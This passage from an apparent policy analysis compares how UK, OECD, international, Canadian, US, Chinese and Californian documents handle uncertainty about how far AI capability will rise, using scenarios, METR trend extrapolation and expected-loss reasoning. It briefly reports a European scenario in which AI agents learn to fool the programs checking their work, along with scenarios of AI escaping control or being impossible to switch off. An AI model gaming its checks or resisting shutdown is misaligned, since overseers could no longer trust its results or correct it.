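The office consulted more than 50 experts. Their estimates for the arrival of the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it would never arrive. Some expected more computing power, data and money to keep producing breakthroughs with existing designs, while others thought researchers would need new designs to maintain the pace.

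The office thought it "almost certain" that the best models would improve over the next few years if developers kept getting the resources they needed, but it didn't estimate where the improvement would end. It named four developments that could make the current approach falter: a shortage of computing power, an end to the gains from making models bigger, a shortage of good data, and weak demand. Weak demand would cut off the money that pays for progress, though it isn't a limit on what AI could do.

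The office wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI that people misused or failed to control. It added that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely, because a system would have to outpace people's defences, gain control of critical systems and prevent anyone from switching it off.

A minister could quote the first statement in favour of a large safety programme and the second against it. Neither gives a probability, which matters for deciding how much to spend. Most people would call both a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance "highly unlikely", but in Charles Jones's central case, a 1% risk of extinction justifies enormous spending and a 0.1% risk justifies none. The office concluded only that work on today's risks was likely to be good preparation for some future ones.

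The Government Office for Science offered five scenarios for 2030 instead of a forecast, and described them more fully in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). Capability was only one of the five uncertainties behind them. The others were who owns and can use AI, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Taking two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. Officials removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

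Highly capable AI appears in two of the five scenarios. In one, open-source developers release powerful but unpredictable models. In the other, very general systems spread through the economy, and one of them may be too general to test in every use. Two more scenarios describe the trouble weaker systems could cause. In one, companies automate jobs with narrow AI and provoke a public backlash. In the other, the authorities struggle with a large number of moderately capable tools, some made for criminals. In the last scenario, "AI Disappoints", capabilities improve more slowly than many people expected and investors look elsewhere.

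The office gave none of these futures more weight than the rest, and we can't infer weights by counting them because the experts chose them for variety. Officials also left out any largely pleasant future because they wanted difficult problems to test policies on.

### A higher floor in 2026

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced these scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes three possible paths for capability. By 2030, AI may outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks, match most people at most of them, or outperform experts at virtually all of them. Each of the two lower paths has two scenarios, and the highest has one, "Take-Off".

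Officials left the likelihood of each scenario out of the project's scope, but they still had to decide which futures to include. On their five-point scale for capability in 2030, even a score of 1 means AI substantially more capable than today's. In the "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and good data and reach the limits of current designs. Even in that scenario, by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and beats experts at tasks whose results a computer can check. So none of the 2026 scenarios has AI capability levelling off near today's level, and the office says without qualification that AI capabilities "will continue to increase".

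Recent progress explains much of this confidence. The office cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks that the best models can complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is one doubling about every three months. An annex to the scenarios gives an older estimate of one doubling every seven months, a rate at which the length would have reached only about 40 minutes by February 2026.

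In the middle path, AI can complete tasks by 2030 that would take an experienced person a month or longer. Starting from 12 hours, the length of software tasks AI can complete would reach a working month of 160 hours in early 2027 if it kept doubling every three months, and in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven. The middle path therefore looks rather cautious for software. The office points out that this measure covers one kind of work at partial reliability, and that its scenarios don't simply extend a single benchmark.

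Its language about danger has also changed. The 2026 key findings state that without government intervention AI could cause "potentially even existential harms". They no longer add that many experts think this highly unlikely, and they don't give a probability instead.

British departments use the scenarios to test their policies. The Department of Health and Social Care went further than the office by treating high AI capability as a baseline assumption. It reasoned that the question for health care was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It kept the three scenarios with the most capable AI and left out the two in which progress slows.

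This applies the strong reading of the Asilomar principle. It is a sensible way to find out how a health service would cope with very capable AI, but it can't show whether a plan would fail if AI does less than expected. Suppose the department trained fewer doctors because it expected AI to do much of their work. In "Slow Burn", public opposition deters some hospitals from using AI, and AI replaces few health workers. The plan would fail in that kind of future, which the department left out.

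"Slow Burn" also warns against mistaking a slowdown for a ceiling. In its outlook to 2040, the office suggests that slow progress could leave institutions more "surprised" by a later breakthrough, because developers would keep looking for designs that avoid the old limits.

### Ranges without weights

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, considers a wider range. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The resulting AI in 2030 ranges from about as capable as it was when they wrote to matching or surpassing people in most or all respects. They conclude that the evidence is "insufficient to discount" any of the four scenarios and assign no probabilities.

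They did, however, interview nine experts, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The experts expected AI to have abilities like those in the two middle scenarios by 2030, but all of them thought a wide range was plausible. Some thought that range included superintelligence by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even over several decades. The interviews are weak evidence that the middle scenarios are more likely, since nine people are a small sample and they had little confidence in their own predictions.

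To make the scenarios concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated METR's measurements. For the accelerating scenario they assumed that each doubling of task length would come 10% faster than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, then n doublings take

7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The end of June 2030 is 56 months after the end of October 2025. If task length doubled every seven months, it would double eight times in that period and grow 256-fold. Under the 10% assumption, it would double about fifteen times and grow more than 30,000-fold. The formula gives an infinite number of doublings after 70 months, so the assumption can't hold for long. Hobbs and colleagues sensibly report the result only as "more than a month". But they chose the size of the acceleration, which nobody has measured.

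They also give evidence for and against each scenario. They note that AI systems already help improve the algorithms used to build AI, which favours acceleration. As evidence against it, they cite a controlled trial in which AI assistants did not make expert programmers more productive in their own field, though other studies found gains. For a historical comparison, they use DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as researchers invented new methods. This example shows that progress in a technology can accelerate for two decades, but it is as easy to think of a technology whose progress did not.

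They advise governments to consider "the full range" when making policy. This is the weak reading, and it leaves ministers to decide how much to spend on each possibility.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, is the second edition of a scientific review that world leaders called for at the 2023 summit. It uses OECD scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers a more specific picture of the possible outcomes. The law firm Wiggin quotes its conclusion that by 2030 progress could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. According to the report, shortages of data or energy could cause a plateau, and AI that speeds up AI research could cause acceleration. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in its summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, that the report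 makes no specific policy recommendations.

This is a reasonable division of labour, since ministers have to choose how cautious to be. But a list of plausible futures also leaves them to judge how probable each one is, which Bengio's colleagues are better placed to do. A minister who reads that a plateau and a dramatic acceleration are both plausible can't tell whether the odds are even or a hundred to one. Giving the spread of expert forecasts alongside the scenarios, as promised in the report's foreword, is therefore more useful than giving the scenarios alone.

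### Advice that asks governments to prepare

Other advisers do tell governments what to do. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop for about 30 security officials, researchers and people from the AI industry. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) presents the results. It describes five paths for AI capability, from a stall to an exponential rise that ends in AI far more capable than people by 2030. It calls a stall unlikely at current rates of progress and suggests that causing one might take a global catastrophe.

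Combining the five paths with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers gave 30 scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five, mostly extreme ones, because extreme scenarios were harder to deal with and governments tended to neglect them. They also treated a plateau and continued fast progress as largely interchangeable, arguing that a government living through a plateau might not know whether it would last, since a breakthrough could end it at any time. A planner who couldn't tell a ceiling from a pause would gain little from the ceiling, though a long pause would at least leave more time to prepare.

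The scenarios were chosen partly for their difficulty, so they can't show that extreme futures are likely. The paper argues instead that even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were "only five percent", it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plans for it. The 5% is an illustration rather than an estimate, but giving a number makes the argument clearer than most, because readers can weigh it against the possible losses.

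At a credence of 0.05 in the high state, the expected loss in the invented table is 10 for carrying on and 12.5 for preparing, so the government should carry on. But if preparing needlessly lost 5 instead of 10, the expected loss from preparing would be 7.75, and the government should prepare. Writing contingency plans and practising with them takes few resources, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota are probably right about the measures this argument is meant to support.

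They also want governments to prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. The table's threshold of 0.69 for restricting AI is based on the assumption that needless restrictions deprive people of useful technology. A ban on only AGI and superintelligence would deprive them of much less if AI levelled off, since nobody could build the banned systems anyway. If such a ban lost 12 in the low state, only 2 more than preparing, the threshold would fall from 0.69 to 2/22, or about 0.09.

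This is a better case for a narrow ban than the 5% alone provides, though it still doesn't reach 5%. It also depends on whether regulators can tell which systems are close to the line. If they had to license hundreds of ordinary models to catch one dangerous one, much of the lost 55 would return. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would add that the loss from uncontrolled superintelligence could be far larger than the table allows, since they think control methods are not on track to be ready in time.

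American advisers reached a similar conclusion but put less emphasis on a ban. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and the Future of Life Institute brought about 80 people to the US Capitol. According to the Federation's report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), some participants expected AGI within the decade, others expected it in ten to twenty years, and a few thought the idea too vague or distant for policymakers to spend much time on. Despite this disagreement, participants broadly agreed that "uncertainty itself strengthens the case for early planning".

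Uncertainty alone can't justify early planning, since the case for it would have been stronger if people had been certain that AGI would arrive in 2028. The justification comes from the participants' next argument, that serious risks could emerge faster than governments can respond once AI systems become more autonomous. The federation itself concludes only that uncertainty "does not justify inaction", a more careful claim that is close to the Rio version of the precautionary principle.

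The federation lists options such as war games, independent testing of models, secure channels for companies to report incidents, and a coordination centre partly modelled on the US National Counterterrorism Center. Participants called for "no-regrets" steps. War games about AI-assisted cyberattacks easily meet that standard, because today's models can already help attackers. A new national centre is harder to justify on those grounds, because existing agencies might be able to do most of its work if AI levelled off soon.

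The federation also wants officials to agree on signposts, such as AI that can automate much of research and development or work alone for long periods. A government would reconsider its plans when one of these appeared. Nobody has specified how to measure the signposts or how to respond to them, so they can't yet serve as triggers.

In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a low-ceiling scenario called "Plateau". A shortage of data limits progress, and AI agents learn to fool the programs that check their work instead of mastering their tasks. American investment stalls, Europe builds on open-source models, and by 2027 smaller, cheaper systems run locally and suit local languages. The Centre finished the scenario in April 2025 and underestimated early progress. In the scenario, models still struggle with basic reasoning in 2026, but that year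 METR measured models completing software tasks that take people 12 hours. A plateau could still come later and at a higher level.

In the "Plateau" scenario, AI progress slows and countries that invested in small, adaptable models come out ahead. The scenario is useful because it describes what a European government could gain from a low ceiling, whereas officials often treat a slowdown as the safe case, in which they only waste some money on precautions. But if the largest models kept improving, the same investment would leave these countries dependent on foreign companies, so governments would need to know whether it was worth making in both cases.

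Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) offers four scenarios to help officials question their assumptions, "not as predictions". Canada's new national strategy, *AI for All*, focuses on building an industry. *AI for All, Security for Whom* (Eom, 2026) says the strategy uses the vocabulary of security while committing billions to computing power, talent and Canadian companies. A government can therefore hold a workshop on uncontrollable superintelligence and still spend most of its AI budget on adoption.

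### Plans for winning and plans for using

The United States and China have built their main AI plans around competition and adoption. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". It covers faster innovation, new data centres and power supplies, and exports of American AI, but contains no forecast of where AI progress will end. The Government Office for Science says American policy has moved from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" approach aimed at global leadership.

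The plan takes some account of what AI might become, since it also calls for research on controlling AI systems and for government tests of the national security risks in the most advanced models. But the federation reported in January 2026 that the American government still had no robust contingency plans for future systems that cause widespread harm.

President Trump's remark to the United Nations about winning superintelligence comes closer to stating a belief about the ceiling, since it makes sense only if superintelligence can be built. But he gave no probability, and his administration's most forceful action on AI capability that year, the short-lived order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, concerned existing systems.

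China's government has put more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. Participants at the federation's meeting said its "AI Plus" policy aims to bring AI into existing sectors such as manufacturing and health care. In guidelines from August 2025, the State Council set targets for the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials can meet these targets with systems that are good enough, so they don't need a view on how capable the best systems will become. Participants also saw signs that Chinese leaders were paying more attention to advanced AI.

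Trying to be first and concentrating on adoption would do best in different futures. In the British "Take-Off" scenario, even a small lead in capability could leave a rival defenceless, so being first would be very valuable. In "Slow Burn", the United States keeps only a narrow lead, and China gains from its factories, energy supply and skill at putting AI to use. A country that cares mainly about being first is therefore betting on a high ceiling, even if nobody in its government has said so. Concentrating on adoption is less risky, because AI that is already useful will stay useful if progress continues, but a country that does this would lose most if a rival's lead suddenly became decisive.

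### Uncertainty in California

Experts were still arguing when California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Supporters argued that the state should act before such a harm occurred. Opponents included scholars who thought the evidence was too weak for a binding law. Bommasani and colleagues called for a high standard of evidence during this dispute.

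Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. He agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, but he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

This could mean waiting until an analysis shows where capabilities are heading, which could take a very long time. More than a year later, Hobbs and colleagues still couldn't rule out either a stall or AI that surpasses people by 2030. It could also mean writing a law that takes account of that whole range. The analysis for such a law was largely available already, and the lack of a forecast was no reason to delay.

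California chose something closer to the second. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise safety concerns. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and from 2027 state officials must recommend each year whether to update its definitions. It doesn't require developers to show that their models are safe, so it burdens them much less than SB 1047 would have.

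SB 53 is consistent with the views of people who thought the evidence too thin to justify SB 1047, and with those of Casper and his colleagues, who argued that transparency rules help produce better evidence. Neither group had to change its view of how capable AI would become. But the law relies on someone acting on what companies disclose. If a company reported that its next model might be beyond anyone's control, SB 53 alone would not stop it from building the model.

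| Document or policy | View of the ceiling | Probability | Main reason for its approach | Time horizon | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* | More capable soon, end point unknown | None; many experts call an existential threat highly unlikely | Evidence can't settle the question | 2030 | Four obstacles to scaling |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 scenarios | Above today's level | Outside the scope | Policies should work in different futures | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Signs that departments choose for themselves |
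| Hobbs and colleagues | Anything from a stall to beyond human level | None | Evidence can't exclude any scenario | 2030 | No set trigger |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Plateau, steady progress or acceleration | Draws on outside forecasts | Informs policy without recommending any | 2030 | New evidence |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Stall unlikely | 5% as an illustration | Size of the possible harm | 2030 | A finding that the risk is tolerable |
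| Federation of American Scientists | Unsettled | None | Risks could outpace governments | No fixed date | Capability signposts |
| *America's AI Action Plan* | Unstated; the race matters most if it is high | None | Competition | No fixed date | No set trigger |
| China's "AI Plus" | Unstated; works even if it is low | None | Adoption | Targets for 2027 and 2030 | No set trigger |
| California's SB 53 | Unstated | None | Need for information | No end date | Yearly review of definitions |
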